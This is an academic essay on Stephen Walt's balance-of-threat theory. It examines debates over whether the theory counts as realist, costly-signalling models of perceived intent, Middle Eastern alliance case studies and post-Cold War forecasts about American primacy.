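In 2000 the journal *International Security* printed replies from Peter Feaver, Gunther Hellmann, Schweller, Jeffrey Taliaferro and William Wohlforth, but none from Walt, under the title *Brother, Can You Spare a Paradigm?*

Wohlforth objected that the new definition excludes Waltz. Waltz wrote that the aims of states "may be endlessly varied", said that his theory did not need to assume rationality, and counted political stability and competence as parts of a state's capability. Each of these contradicts one of the three core assumptions. John Mearsheimer, another leading realist, also stresses in *Reckless States and Realism* that Waltz did not assume rational actors, and thinks scholars have paid too little attention to this. Legro and Moravcsik had noticed the difficulty and called Waltz's reluctance to state such assumptions curious, but they judged his theory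 broadly consistent with theirs. It is awkward to define realism in a way that its best-known modern theorist only roughly satisfies. Still, this doesn't help Walt much, because perceived hostility, unlike competence, is not part of a state's strength.

Taliaferro defended the study of perceptions. In the realist work he had in mind, leaders' perceptions connect power to policy. In this account, when the distribution of power changes, leaders notice, perhaps late or imperfectly, and then act. Wohlforth said something similar about his own research on the Cold War, in which leaders' assessments seemed to follow real power better than the crude measures political scientists use. Legro and Moravcsik accepted the principle and wrote that if changes in perception mostly follow changes in power, the work is realist and they would withdraw their criticism.

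But Taliaferro and Wohlforth were defending perceptions of power, while Walt's fourth source of threat is a perception of intent. As the Finnish case showed, the two can change separately. Taliaferro also allowed realists to include domestic politics and ideology, provided these are not the primary causes of foreign policy. Walt lets the most important source of threat vary, so this rule would oddly make his theory realist when it explains one alliance and not realist when it explains another.

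Schweller pointed out that the realists Hans Morgenthau, E. H. Carr, Arnold Wolfers, Raymond Aron and Henry Kissinger all distinguished states satisfied with the existing order from states that want to change it. He argued that they were right to, because states can use power to attack other countries or to protect them, as the United States did with the Marshall Plan, and nobody can predict foreign policy without knowing what the power is for. That is a sensible argument for including intentions in a theory of alliances, but a weaker argument that the theory is realist. Legro and Moravcsik read Morgenthau as describing policies states adopt when their relative power changes, not wants they have regardless of power. Wolfers, who is on Schweller's list, had warned that the distinction deprives realist theory of its "determinate and predictive character".

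In Feaver's view, realism is also about the consequences of what states do. States may act out of pride, ideology or domestic pressure, but those that ignore the distribution of power will suffer for it. A realist who takes this view can accept many kinds of motive. Walt's theory could also be tested by checking whether countries that align with their most threatening neighbour usually regret it. Feaver saw that nothing could refute the theory if researchers called a policy unwise because it failed. This would repeat the problem of after-the-fact coding, this time in judging the policy instead of the threat. Legro and Moravcsik liked the proposal but thought it needed a baseline like theirs, since the test depends on specifying what a state attentive to power would have done.

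Hellmann doubted that schools of thought have core assumptions. He thought they had family resemblances, like relatives who look alike though no single feature is common to them all. He compared the attempt to redraw the boundaries to a hostile takeover bid, and he saw little harm in Walt calling himself a realist. Legro and Moravcsik respected this position but pointed out that Hellmann still expected scholars to be able to tell the schools apart.

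Legro and Moravcsik answered all five by saying that the label "realist" applies to arguments, not to people. A scholar may combine realist and liberal arguments, as they do themselves, but should say which is which. They asked why an explanation that combines the two should count as an extension of realism rather than of liberalism. The replies do not really answer this, and they do not offer another set of assumptions that would include Walt's theory and exclude liberal theories. Schweller and Wohlforth do show that the proposed definition is stricter than much of the realist tradition, but that is a reason to look for a better definition.

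### Structure that only shapes and shoves

Stacie Goddard and Nexon offer a way to include Walt in Waltz's school of realism without redefining that school. Nexon explains in a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva that they take seriously Waltz's remark that the structure of world politics only "shapes and shoves" states. Structure is one of several influences on foreign policy, and governments can ignore it. On this reading, Waltz left room for theories about the other influences, and Walt's is one of them.

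Nexon arranges balance-of-power theories along a scale. At the strong end, balancing prevents any state from dominating the rest. At the weak end, pressures to balance affect events but need not produce a balance. He puts Waltz fairly near the strong end, while allowing that other factors can outweigh the pressure to balance. He also sees a danger for Walt, because the more realists explain threat by social ideas or interest groups, the less they need the absence of a world government to explain anything. Nexon thinks this is why most constructivists like Walt's theory so much.

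The reading is probably fair to Waltz. On this reading, though, his theory is compatible with Walt's partly because it rules out very little that a particular state might do. Anyone who defends the realist label for Walt's theory in this way has to find a testable theory elsewhere.

*A tale of two realisms* (2022), a later post on the same blog, argues that including intentions and domestic upheaval makes realism stronger and brings it closer to its older, classical form. It also asks why shared international beliefs can't matter too, if ideology can make a state look threatening. Legro and Moravcsik could quote that question as evidence for their side, because it doesn't indicate where the list of realist causes should stop.

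### What hangs on the label

For many purposes, it matters little whether a theory is called realist. David Lake argues that international relations has made more progress through modest theories of particular subjects, which borrow whatever works, than through contests between major schools of thought. A diplomat who wants to know whether a neighbour will join a hostile alliance can use Walt's theory without caring whether it is realist. A theory can also be testable without being realist.

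But the label does decide which theory gets credit for correct predictions. In a hypothetical test, a researcher fixes the weights in advance and applies Walt's theory to 40 alliances. The theory predicts 34 correctly with all four sources of threat, and 28 with only power, proximity and offensive capability. If the whole theory is realist, realism gets credit for 34. If Legro and Moravcsik are right, it gets credit for 28, and the gain of six supports whatever theory explains perceived intent. Both sides can use this comparison because it shows how much perceived intent contributes without requiring them to agree first on a definition of realism.

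Which theory gets the credit matters because people draw general lessons from it. A government that hears of 34 successes for realism may conclude that it should watch other states' armies and ignore their politics, even though some of those successes came from watching their politics. Legro and Moravcsik would prefer researchers to explain first what states want and believe, and then use power to explain how the resulting bargain turns out. That would require a separate theory of perceived intent.

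### Beliefs that follow from costly signals

Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd have developed such a theory, which is the most promising repair to Walt's. In *Rational Theory of International Politics*, Glaser explains a state's strategy by its motives (security or "greed"), its material situation, and its information, above all what it knows about its adversary's motives. Governments get this information largely from costly signals, actions that a hostile state would be less willing to take than a benign one. A standard example is giving up weapons useful mainly for invasion.

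Kydd's (2000) central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* is that trustworthy states can use such signals to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. A much simpler calculation than his shows why. Let t be a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will return its restraint. The state gains G from restraint if the rival returns it and loses L if the rival takes advantage. The risk is worth taking when tG > (1 − t)L, or t > L/(G + L).

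Suppose L is 4 for every state. A benign state values cooperation at 6, so it shows restraint once t passes 0.4. A hostile state would rather expand and values cooperation at only 1, so it waits until t passes 0.8. When t is between these values, only benign states show restraint, so an observer who sees restraint can relax. Above 0.8, both kinds show restraint, so the observer learns nothing from it.

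Restraint is a less clear signal in real cases, because some hostile states bluff by showing it and some benign ones are too frightened to risk it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its neighbour is hostile, and that hostile states show restraint 20% of the time and benign states 80%. Of 100 such neighbours, 30 would be hostile and 70 benign. Six of the hostile ones and 56 of the benign ones would show restraint. So if the neighbour shows restraint, the chance that it is hostile falls to 6 in 62, or about 10%. If it does not, the chance rises to 24 in 38, or about 63%.

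A gesture that both kinds of state make 90% of the time, such as a speech about peace, does not change the probability that the neighbour is hostile. Of the 100 neighbours, 27 of the 30 hostile ones and 63 of the 70 benign ones would make it, so the probability that a neighbour making it is hostile is 27 in 90, which is still 0.3.

This makes it harder to adjust perceived intent after the fact. In the earlier example of the country that joined its most threatening neighbour, C, an analyst saved the theory by cutting C's intent score from 8 to 1. If we treat those scores as probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 that C is hostile, the odds of hostility have to fall from 4:1 to 1:9, a factor of 36. Each act of restraint divides the odds by only 4, so two acts would lower the probability to 0.2 and a third to about 0.06. The new score is therefore justified only if the record shows about three separate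 acts of restraint by C, all before the alliance.

The model also predicts which way a government's opinion will change, even when its starting opinion is unknown. Unless the government is already certain, it should become less suspicious if another state shows restraint and more suspicious if that state refuses to. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the directions it predicts.

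Some looseness remains. If the analyst assumes that hostile states show restraint 60% of the time instead of 20%, the same act lowers the chance of hostility only from 0.3 to about 0.24. Someone therefore has to set these percentages in advance, perhaps by counting how often past governments showed restraint while their archives record plans for attack. The arithmetic also shows what a careful reasoner would believe, while Walt's theory depends on what governments actually believe. A test would still have to check whether governments changed their minds when, according to the model, they should have.

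### Why Legro and Moravcsik still say no

Glaser called an earlier version of his theory "contingent realism", but Legro and Moravcsik thought it was institutionalism. States can learn more about each other's motives while power stays the same, for instance when an arms control agreement lets each side inspect the other. Legro and Moravcsik noted that the central idea of Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony*, the standard institutionalist work, was already to explain cooperation by how easily states can get such information. Glaser had already argued that his theory did not make states altruistic or put an authority above them. Legro and Moravcsik answered that scholars had not debated either idea for nearly half a century, so rejecting them does not make a theory realist.

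Legro and Moravcsik have a similar objection to dividing states into greedy and benign ones. If preferences are fixed and always conflict, there are no benign states to identify. A government that treats every rival as hostile puts the probability of hostility at 1, and no amount of restraint can lower it, because the government has ruled out the possibility that a benign state is showing that restraint. Signals therefore work only on governments that have already given up the worst-case assumption. In other work, Kydd also uses democracy and ideology to explain how states recognise one another's motives, and they would count those as liberal or epistemic causes.

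Glaser has a partial answer, because some of what makes a signal informative is material. As a George Washington University article on his theory explains, a weaker state can defend itself against a stronger one if they are far apart or if it has capable nuclear forces. Such a state loses less if a rival exploits its restraint. In the calculation above, cutting L from 4 to 1 lowers the benign state's threshold from 0.4 to about 0.14 and the hostile state's from 0.8 to 0.5. Benign states can then show restraint even when they are quite suspicious, so they have more chances to reveal their motives. Geography and weapons therefore affect what governments can learn about one another, but they don't determine it, because two equally secure states can still have different motives.

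Legro and Moravcsik's own definition leaves some room for perceived intent. They allow realists to assume the worst when governments cannot distinguish real threats from false ones, and whether governments can do so depends on the available signals. If hostile and benign states would all behave alike, a cautious government can base its judgment on little except power, distance and weapons. Perceived intent can change the prediction when they would behave differently. Before any alliance forms, forecasters can check whether the state being judged has had a chance to do something that a hostile state would probably have refused to do.

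## Historical case studies: was hostile intent measured apart from the alliance it explains?

Most of the evidence for balance-of-threat theory comes from historical cases, above all from Walt's study of the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. Walt complained in *The Origins of Alliances* that earlier writers rarely tested their general claims systematically, so he examined a whole region over a quarter of a century. He counted 36 alliances, involving 86 decisions by individual governments, and concluded that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. This result supports the theory only if he could tell which states looked hostile without relying on who allied against them.

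### How Walt coded the Middle East

Walt tells the region's diplomatic history in two long chapters and then sorts the alliances by cause. He has no scale for perceived intent and infers it case by case from the record, so he uses the same chapters to establish which states looked aggressive and to report which states allied with each other. Darwich (2015), in *Ideational and Material Forces in Threat Perception*, quotes the political scientist James Goldgeier's complaint that Walt stresses perceptions and beliefs but leaves their origins to "case-by-case empirical study".

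Walt also counts two kinds of balancing, one that uses military means for military ends and one that uses political means to damage an opponent's image and legitimacy. This is a sensible description of Arab politics in the 1950s, when a hostile radio campaign could endanger a king. But it means a government can balance by joining a conference and denouncing a rival, which makes balancing easier to find.

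Intent is even harder to score because Walt also says that states tend to bandwagon when they hope the threatening power will become less aggressive. A government that thinks its neighbour is hostile should therefore balance, unless it also thinks the neighbour might become less hostile. A coder would need evidence of both beliefs from before the government chose a side.

Another problem is that a list of alliances leaves out the times when threatened states could have allied and did not. By Walt's account, the Arab states formed their first effective alliance against Israel only in 1973, and in the fighting of 1969 and 1970 the others left Egypt to bear the burden. Walt argues that Nasser's bid to dominate the Arab world prevented an effective alliance until he died in 1970. That is plausible, and it fits the theory if Arab rulers feared Egypt more than Israel. But showing that they did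 requires evidence of what they feared in 1969, which a list of alliances does not provide.

### Saudi Arabia changes sides

In February 1955 Iraq and Turkey signed a defence treaty that Britain, Pakistan and Iran later joined. It became known as the Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed alliance against the Soviet Union. That October, Saudi Arabia and Syria signed defence treaties with Egypt, Iraq's rival for leadership of the Arab world. Walt attributes their choice to fear of the Pact and to the unpopularity of Western influence. In 1957 the Saudis broke with Egypt and joined the kings of Jordan and Iraq. Walt argues that Nasser's success had made Egypt a greater threat to its neighbours than Iraq was. On this reading, Saudi Arabia was balancing both times, although in 1957 it sided with Iraq, which it had balanced against in 1955.

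A ruler can have good reasons to change his mind in two years, and Nasser's prestige rose greatly after the Suez crisis of 1956. But an American offer of aid may also explain the Saudi break with Egypt. Early in 1957 the United States announced the Eisenhower Doctrine, which offered money and military support to Middle Eastern governments that resisted communism, and Walt says that this encouraged the break. If the offer was the main reason, the break was not chiefly a response to threat.

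Saudi papers could show that Walt was wrong about either year. If the king's advisers wrote in the summer of 1955 that Nasser was the greater danger and that joining him was safer, the treaty with Egypt was bandwagoning. If they thought no worse of Nasser in 1957 than in 1955, and mainly discussed what Washington would pay, threat does not explain the change of sides. So the theory can fail in this case, but Walt does not rate Egypt and Iraq separately at any date before the October treaties, so a reader cannot tell how much contrary evidence would have changed his verdict.

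The case of Jordan shows that Walt's method let him record behaviour other than balancing. In Walt's account, Nasser exploited nationalist feeling to intimidate a vulnerable Jordan into accepting Egyptian leadership, which looks like bandwagoning by a weak state.

### Better evidence from Southwest Asia

Walt's later article, *Testing theories of alliance formation*, covers Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. Some of its evidence on intent is much older than the alliances. In 1943 the Shah of Iran told American officials that a guarantee from Washington would help against "the ever-growing Soviet threat". During the Second World War he also called the United States an especially valuable ally because it had no frontier with Iran and "no selfish ends to serve" there. Iran joined the Baghdad Pact in 1955 and signed an agreement with Washington in 1959. A reader of only the wartime papers could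 have scored the Soviet Union as threatening and the United States as benign more than ten years before Iran made either commitment.

The Turkish evidence is at least as good. In 1946 Moscow proposed joint control of the Turkish Straits, which would have allowed Soviet bases there, and Turkey said it would resist by force, alone if necessary. Turkey joined NATO in 1952. A coder can date the Soviet demand and read it as a sign of intent without knowing anything about NATO.

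Statements to a possible protector need more caution, because a government that wants aid has reason to exaggerate its fears. Walt quotes a French director of the World Bank who said early in the Cold War that Europe must "keep up this indispensable Communist scare" because it brought American help. Papers that officials wrote for one another are better evidence than requests for weapons, and memoirs are worse. Walt cites Ayub Khan's statement that Indian hostility had forced Pakistan to look for allies, but Ayub published it in 1967, 13 years after Pakistan allied with the United States.

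India's quarrel with China comes closest to isolating perceived intent. Nehru had courted China in the 1950s, and he ordered Indian troops to outflank the Chinese on the disputed border because he was convinced China would not attack in force. China did attack in force in 1962. During the fighting, India begged the United States to intervene, and it received $130 million of Soviet arms by May 1964 and $92 million of American arms by 1965. The distance between India and China had not changed, and China's resources had not suddenly grown. A coder could score the change in perceived intent from the war itself, without looking at who supplied India afterwards. But almost any theory of alliances would expect a country to look for help after an invasion, so India's response is only weak evidence for Walt's theory over its rivals.

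In the article, Walt also reclassifies a case that seems to contradict the theory. He writes that Turkey's late alignment with the winning side in the Second World War, which might look like bandwagoning, was an attempt to win British or American support against the Soviet Union. He is probably right, given Turkey's long fear of Russia. But the same act could count as balancing or bandwagoning depending on the motive, and Walt assigned the motive when he already knew that Turkey had gone on to join the West.

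In a note, Walt forecast that as Iran's revolutionary fervour faded, the nearness of the Soviet Union would encourage Tehran to restore at least friendly relations with Washington. The Soviet Union broke up three years later and no longer bordered Iran, so the forecast never had a fair test. Walt also gave no date for the change and no way to measure fervour. In another note, he wrote that Iran had responded to an American naval build-up in the Persian Gulf by improving its ties with Moscow, as the theory would predict. Better relations with either superpower could therefore count in the theory's favour. The claim about the navy is easier to test, because anyone can record when the ships arrived and what Iran did next.

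### Which threat comes first?

David Priess tried to separate the four sources of threat in a 1996 study of the Gulf Cooperation Council, which Saudi Arabia and five smaller Gulf monarchies founded in 1981. Darwich reports that Priess found that the states had balanced against the main threat, as Walt would expect, but that the four sources were too highly correlated for him to detect the effect of each.

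In a regression, the variance of the estimated effect of intent is proportional to 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in intent that the other three sources account for. If R² were 0.8, the variance would be five times as large as it would be if intent were unrelated to the other sources. Walt's 36 alliances would then contain about as much information about the effect of intent as seven alliances in which the four sources varied independently. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but it shows why adding more cases in which a strong, close and well-armed neighbour also looks hostile would help very little.

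F. Gregory Gause, a Gulf specialist, looked for cases in which the sources of threat diverge. His article *Balancing What?* (2003) examined alliance choices that Saudi Arabia, Syria and Jordan made about the Gulf between 1971 and 1991 to test which threats leaders put first when they face several. He found that rulers generally worried more about foreign attempts to stir up opposition at home than about a neighbour's army. In 1980, for instance, Iraq seemed to have the military advantage over Iran, but the Saudis supported Iraq because they feared that Iran's revolution would spread. *Honoring F. Gregory Gause, III's scholarship at an Age of Upheaval* (2026) still calls this a compelling explanation of what the three states did.

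The threat Gause studies, foreign subversion, is easier to score than general hostility because it leaves evidence that researchers can date. His later essay *Threats and Threat Perceptions in the Persian Gulf Region* lists many examples, such as the help that Iraq and Syria each gave to dissidents in the other country. But he thinks that Gulf rulers overestimate how easily outsiders can destabilise them, and that Saddam Hussein greatly exaggerated American hostility in 1990. A count of foreign plots would have missed what Saddam believed. Coders would need to score what the suspected state did separately from what the frightened government thought that state was doing.

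Darwich's account of Syria goes against the ranking. In late 1978 Syria drew closer to Iraq, even though Iraq's government threatened the Syrian regime at home, because Egypt's settlement with Israel had left Syria militarily exposed. Darwich also asks why Syria's secular government, which repressed its own Islamists, sided with revolutionary Iran two years later. The table compares these choices with Saudi Arabia's.

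| Government and date | States it had to compare | Greater military danger | Greater danger at home | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syria, late 1978 | Israel and Iraq | Israel | Iraq | Drew closer to Iraq |
| Saudi Arabia, 1980 | Iraq and Iran | Iraq | Iran | Supported Iraq |
| Syria, 1980 | Iraq and Iran | Iraq | Disputed | Sided with Iran |
| Saudi Arabia, 1990 | Iraq and Iran | Iraq | Iraq | Opposed Iraq |

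Saudi Arabia's choice in 1980 supports Gause's ranking, but Syria's in 1978 contradicts it. Syria's choice in 1980 supports the ranking only if the regime feared Iraqi plots more than Iranian ideas, and a coder would have to establish this from Syrian evidence that predates the alignment. Saudi Arabia's choice in 1990 does not test the ranking, because Iraq was the greater danger in both respects.

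### Would the ranking work elsewhere?

Gause's reason for the ranking could also apply to some states outside the Gulf. Ethnic, religious, tribal and ideological ties cross the Gulf's borders and let governments reach each other's subjects. A forecaster could reasonably expect rulers to fear subversion most where they are insecure and share such ties with their neighbours. The same evidence gives little reason to expect this of secure governments with few cross-border ties, such as Japan's or Australia's.

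A later period in the same region partly tests the ranking. Gause (2017), in *Ideologies, Alignments, and Underbalancing in the New Middle East Cold War*, asks why Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Egypt had not joined forces against Iran, the main regional winner from the upheavals after 2003. He answers that each regime feared the political ideas of possible partners. The Saudis, for example, worried that Turkey's support for elected Islamist governments would strengthen the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement active in many Arab countries. Gause had published the ranking years earlier, so he did not invent it to explain the missing alliance. But he already knew the alliance was missing when he applied the ranking, and he did not say beforehand how much fear would prevent one.

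These fears can also change quickly. Saudi Arabia declared the Brotherhood a terrorist organisation in March 2014, under King Abdullah. After King Salman took the throne in 2015, the foreign minister said that Riyadh had "no problem" with the group. According to *Gulf Security after 2011*, Saudi Arabia again saw it as a threat by 2017, when Mohammed bin Salman became crown prince. Any score for perceived intent therefore needs a date and a note of whose perception it measures.

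The same article argues that the four sources of threat, as Walt and Priess used them, cannot explain why Saudi Arabia treated Qatar, a small neighbour with little military power, as a danger in 2014 and 2017. This goes too far, because Qatar supported the Brotherhood and so could have scored high on hostile intent. But it would have outranked a large, well-armed rival such as Iran only if intent were weighted very heavily, and neither Walt nor Priess had set such a weight. Walt's theory can describe the quarrel with Qatar afterwards, but it would not have led a forecaster to expect it.

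### Barnett's rival explanation

Barnett (1996), in *The Culture of National Security*, explains the Arab alliances of 1955 by identity. Arab governments were arguing about what loyalty to the Arab nation required, particularly whether it allowed an alliance with the West. As Darwich summarises the argument, an Arab ruler threatened rivals by appearing faithful to the group's norms and portraying those rivals as traitors. On this view, Iraq became a problem because it broke one of these norms, and Nasser was dangerous because he could turn other rulers' subjects against them.

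Barnett notes that Walt first describes the dispute over the Baghdad Pact as a matter of power but then gives ideas a large part in the story. He also sees an appeal to identity in Walt's claim that a pan-Arab movement with room for only one leader will make its members suspicious of each other, while monarchies can coexist. Whichever theory deserves the credit, this is one of Walt's most useful claims for researchers coding intent, because they can check a movement's published programme for a demand for a single leader before any alliance forms.

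Some of Barnett's evidence predates the outcome. For the quarrel over the Pact, he cites translated reports of foreign broadcasts from January 1955, about nine months before Saudi Arabia and Syria signed their treaties with Egypt. But broadcasts show what governments wanted their audiences to believe, which may differ from what rulers feared. His explanation of the Gulf Cooperation Council relies partly on an interview with its first secretary-general, who had an interest in presenting it as the natural result of a shared Gulf identity.

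Barnett's theory is also indeterminate. Gause objected in 1999 that it was unclear when states would obey the norms of Arabism and when they would ignore them. Syria ignored them when it intervened in Lebanon against the Palestinians in 1976, as did Egypt when it made peace with Israel in 1979. Barnett accepts that strategy will sometimes be a sufficient explanation and that identity will sometimes be central. This resembles Walt's concession that he cannot say in advance which source of threat will matter most.

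If a government broke a norm without becoming stronger or more aggressive, Barnett would expect its neighbours to turn against it, while Walt would expect little change. Iraq in 1955 is close to such a case, because its treaty with Turkey put no extra Iraqi troops on the Saudi border. But the treaty promised Western support and was part of a bid for regional leadership, so Walt can still explain the reaction by power and intent.

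### Glenn Snyder on danger and the 1930s

Glenn Snyder (not Jack Snyder, Christensen's co-author) questions what a "balance" of threats could mean in *Alliances, Balance, and Stability* (1991). Walt says that threats are out of balance when the most threatening coalition is "significantly more dangerous" than the next. This implies that threats are in balance when both sides are equally dangerous, and Glenn Snyder finds it odd to call a defender dangerous. He adds that "dangerous" mixes what a state can do with what it is resolved to do. If a neighbour moves an army to the border, both its capability and its resolve may increase, and a single score for danger cannot show whether intent added anything.

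Glenn Snyder also points out that Walt relaxed his definitions after the book. In the 1988 article, a state can balance by aligning with one side while keeping cordial relations with the other. This is realistic, but friendly gestures towards a threatening state then no longer count against the theory. A researcher would have to decide beforehand which acts determine a country's alignment, such as hosting one side's troops.

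Snyder judges that the diplomatic history of the 1930s does not support the claim that balancing predominates, although he allows that the decade was hardly typical. Walt himself classes the Nazi-Soviet pact and several East European alignments with Germany as bandwagoning. He still explains the other states' slow response by arguing that Hitler's aims were unclear at first.

According to Gause, Mark Haas found that British and French conservatives feared Soviet ideology more than socialists did, which made them unwilling to ally with Moscow against Germany. This suggests a way to test whether confusion about Hitler caused the delay in forming an alliance against Germany. If it did, politicians who resisted a Soviet alliance should have been noticeably less alarmed by Germany than those who favoured it. If Haas is right, many of those who resisted would have been just as alarmed by Germany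 but even more afraid of communism. Historians could use private letters and party papers from before 1939 to distinguish the two explanations.

### How to code intent independently

In all these studies, the researcher who judged how hostile a state looked already knew which alliances had followed. A new study of the Middle East could avoid this by starting with a list of choices instead of a list of alliances. The list would show the partners available to each government in each year, including years in which no alliance formed. The researcher would then set a cut-off date for the evidence on each choice. For the Saudi treaty with Egypt, this might be December 1954, before Iraq's plans became public.

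The documents also need a selection rule, because someone who knows the outcome may pick the most convenient ones. One possible rule is to use every surviving foreign ministry assessment of the neighbouring states from the year before the cut-off. Coders would score each neighbour's ability to do harm separately from its apparent willingness, without being told which alliance followed. Hiding the outcome is difficult in famous cases, since any historian of the region would recognise Nasser. It would help to remove the names, recruit coders from outside the field and discard the scores of anyone who identifies the case.

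At least two people should score each file, to show whether the evidence constrains their judgement. Suppose two coders read 40 files, each calls the neighbour hostile in half of them, and they agree on 32. They would agree on about 20 by chance, so they reached 12 of the 20 possible agreements beyond chance. This ratio, Cohen's kappa, is 0.6, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. If kappa were close to zero, perceived intent would be too vague to explain anything, even if one coder's scores closely matched the alliances.

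Waltz's theory, Walt's, Gause's ranking and Barnett's account would then each have to predict the same 40 choices, with any weights fixed beforehand. Many of the choices would not distinguish between them. Suppose Walt's and Waltz's theories disagree on only 15, and Walt's is right about 11 of these. If each theory were equally likely to be right about any one of the 15, Walt's would still get at least 11 right about 6% of the time. One region may therefore have too few choices on which the theories disagree to show which predicts better. Researchers could add cases from other regions, but they would learn more about Walt's theory only if the same weights worked in all of them.

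## Forecasts about American primacy, 1991 to 2026

Dated forecasts avoid the worst problem with the Middle Eastern cases, because nobody can adjust a score for hostile intent to fit an alliance that has not formed yet. Realists made many such forecasts after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 and left the United States without a rival of comparable strength. Waltz's theory implied that other major powers would act against the United States because it was the strongest state, while Walt's implied that they had little reason to, as long as they believed it meant them no harm.

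### Waltz's missing coalition

Waltz (1993), in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, wrote that balance-of-power theory leads one to expect other powers, "alone or in concert", to bring American power into balance. He named Germany or a West European state, Japan and China as candidates. He also doubted that NATO would long outlive the Soviet threat. Christopher Layne, another realist, made much the same forecast that year, predicting that there would be several great powers by some point between 2000 and 2010. Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, recalls that most scholars in the 1990s expected American dominance to be brief.

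No coalition formed against the United States. Germany and Japan remained American allies and did not acquire nuclear weapons, and NATO grew from 16 members in 1991 to 32. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, Layne (2006) admitted that his and Waltz's predictions "were wrong", though he still thought the reasoning behind them was right.

Waltz conceded less in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), where he attributed the mistake about NATO to "an underestimation of America's folly". He wrote that balance would return but that the theory "cannot say when", so years without balancing cannot count against his forecast. He explained the delay by arguing that earlier great wars had left several great powers that could quickly form a new balance, and the Cold War had not. That is sensible, but the shortage of great powers was just as visible in 1993, when he could have included it in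 the forecast.

Some of his narrower claims are easier to check. He thought China could keep growing at 7 to 9% a year for another decade or more and would become a great power if it stayed united, and he was right. He also thought Japan's reluctance to acquire nuclear weapons would fade with the memory of the Second World War, but so far it has not faded enough for Japan to acquire them. *The Predatory Hegemon* (Walt, 2026) describes the world as "lopsided multipolarity", with China as the economic and military peer of the United States.

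Waltz was eventually right that American dominance would end, but he was much less right about how other governments would behave. China had plenty of reasons to get rich besides checking American power, and the rich democracies never joined it. The best evidence for him is the partnership between Russia and China, since he warned in 2000 that NATO's expansion would push them together. But he argued this would happen because Russians feared, "with good reason", what NATO would do next, and that explanation is at least as close to Walt's theory as to his own.

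### The forecast that nobody would balance

Walt's side of the comparison also has a timing problem. The clearest statements that other powers would hold back while the United States seemed benign date from the later 1990s, when those powers had already held back for several years. These authors could still predict whether other powers would continue to hold back. In his 2000 paper *Keeping the World "Off Balance"*, Walt argued that distance and American self-restraint had helped to prevent a hostile coalition, and he urged Washington to stay restrained. His argument implies a forecast that other states would begin to balance if American conduct became more threatening.

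The theory also implies that if states ally against threats, an alliance should weaken when its threat disappears. Walt accepted this in *The Ties That Fray* (1998), arguing that Europe and America were drifting apart and that their cooperation had already peaked. The next year, however, NATO fought a war over Kosovo and admitted three new members.

Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, gives four reasons why the allies stayed: institutional inertia, a wish to hedge against uncertainty, the good bargain that American protection offered, and Washington's directing its worst impulses elsewhere. Only the last is clearly about perceived intent, and it is the only one among the original theory's sources of threat. The other three could hold an alliance together for a long time whatever its members thought of American aims.

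In *Preserving the Unipolar Moment* (1997), Michael Mastanduno compared what the two theories implied for the strongest state itself. Waltz's balance-of-power theory implied that American officials should expect challengers and guard their country's relative position, while Walt's balance-of-threat theory implied that they could put off a challenge by reassuring other states. Mastanduno found that security policy fitted Walt's theory, since Washington kept its alliances and tried to reassure the other major powers, but that economic policy fitted Waltz's, since Washington treated those same countries as competitors. In *Debating the Unipolar Moment* (1997), Sheetz and Mastanduno argued about whether realism was still useful for explaining American strategy.

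Vasquez objected that a realist who uses one theory for security and another for trade is protected from being proved wrong on either. The objection is fair unless someone can explain beforehand why security and trade policy should differ, and then find the same split in another country or period. The two policies have not stayed separate in the United States. By 2025, according to Walt, Washington was openly using allies' dependence on its military protection to extract trade concessions.

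Mastanduno's study is also weak evidence about perceived intent, because he examined what American officials did and not how foreign governments interpreted it. And he did not expect reassurance to work forever. He concluded that "eventually, power will check power", a line Waltz quoted with approval.

There were other explanations for the quiet. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the United States was so far ahead that balancing had become too expensive to attempt. Looking back in 2006, Layne thought that Waltz and his followers had missed three things:

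- Second-rank powers had reasons to align with the United States as well as reasons to resist it.
- Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had internal problems.
- It is harder to balance against a state that already dominates than against one that is still rising.

None of this requires anyone to think the United States is benign. The 1990s cannot show whether Walt or Wohlforth was right, because both expected that other states would not balance against the United States. Testing one explanation against the other requires a period in which American conduct changes while American power stays roughly the same.

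### The Iraq war and soft balancing

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 was such a change. The Bush administration had said in 2002 that it would discourage other states from trying to match American power, and it then started a war without UN Security Council authorisation. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war at the United Nations, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkey. But no major power formed an alliance against the United States.

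In separate 2005 articles in *International Security*, Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued that this was a new kind of balancing. Pape defined soft balancing as the use of non-military tools to delay, frustrate and undermine aggressive American military policies. He thought the United States had long escaped balancing because of its reputation for having no aggressive aims, and that the Bush administration was using up that reputation. He warned that if this continued, soft balancing could turn into military balancing. Paul expected soft balancing when a dominant state's behaviour causes concern but does not yet threaten other major powers' sovereignty, and when those powers still need the economic and security benefits the dominant state provides.

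The same issue carried two replies. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth pointed out that governments obstruct one another for many reasons, including trade, regional security, disagreement about the policy itself and domestic politics. Germany's chancellor, for instance, was fighting an election in 2002 in a country where the war was unpopular. They examined the main supposed cases, among them Russia's partnerships with China and India, the European Union's defence plans and the opposition to the war, and concluded that soft balancing explained none of them. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander could not distinguish the alleged soft balancing from routine diplomatic friction, and noted that European governments had not raised military spending as if they faced a new danger.

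Lieber and Alexander explained the absence of balancing by arguing that American policy threatened only a few hostile regimes and terrorist groups, so most states had nothing to balance against. That is balance-of-threat theory. Pape used the same theory to explain why states were balancing. Two accounts that disagree about both the cause and the outcome therefore each count as a success for it:

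| | Other states balanced | Other states did not balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States looked threatening | Pape's reading; fits the theory | Counts against the theory |
| The United States did not look threatening | Counts against the theory | Lieber and Alexander's reading; fits the theory |

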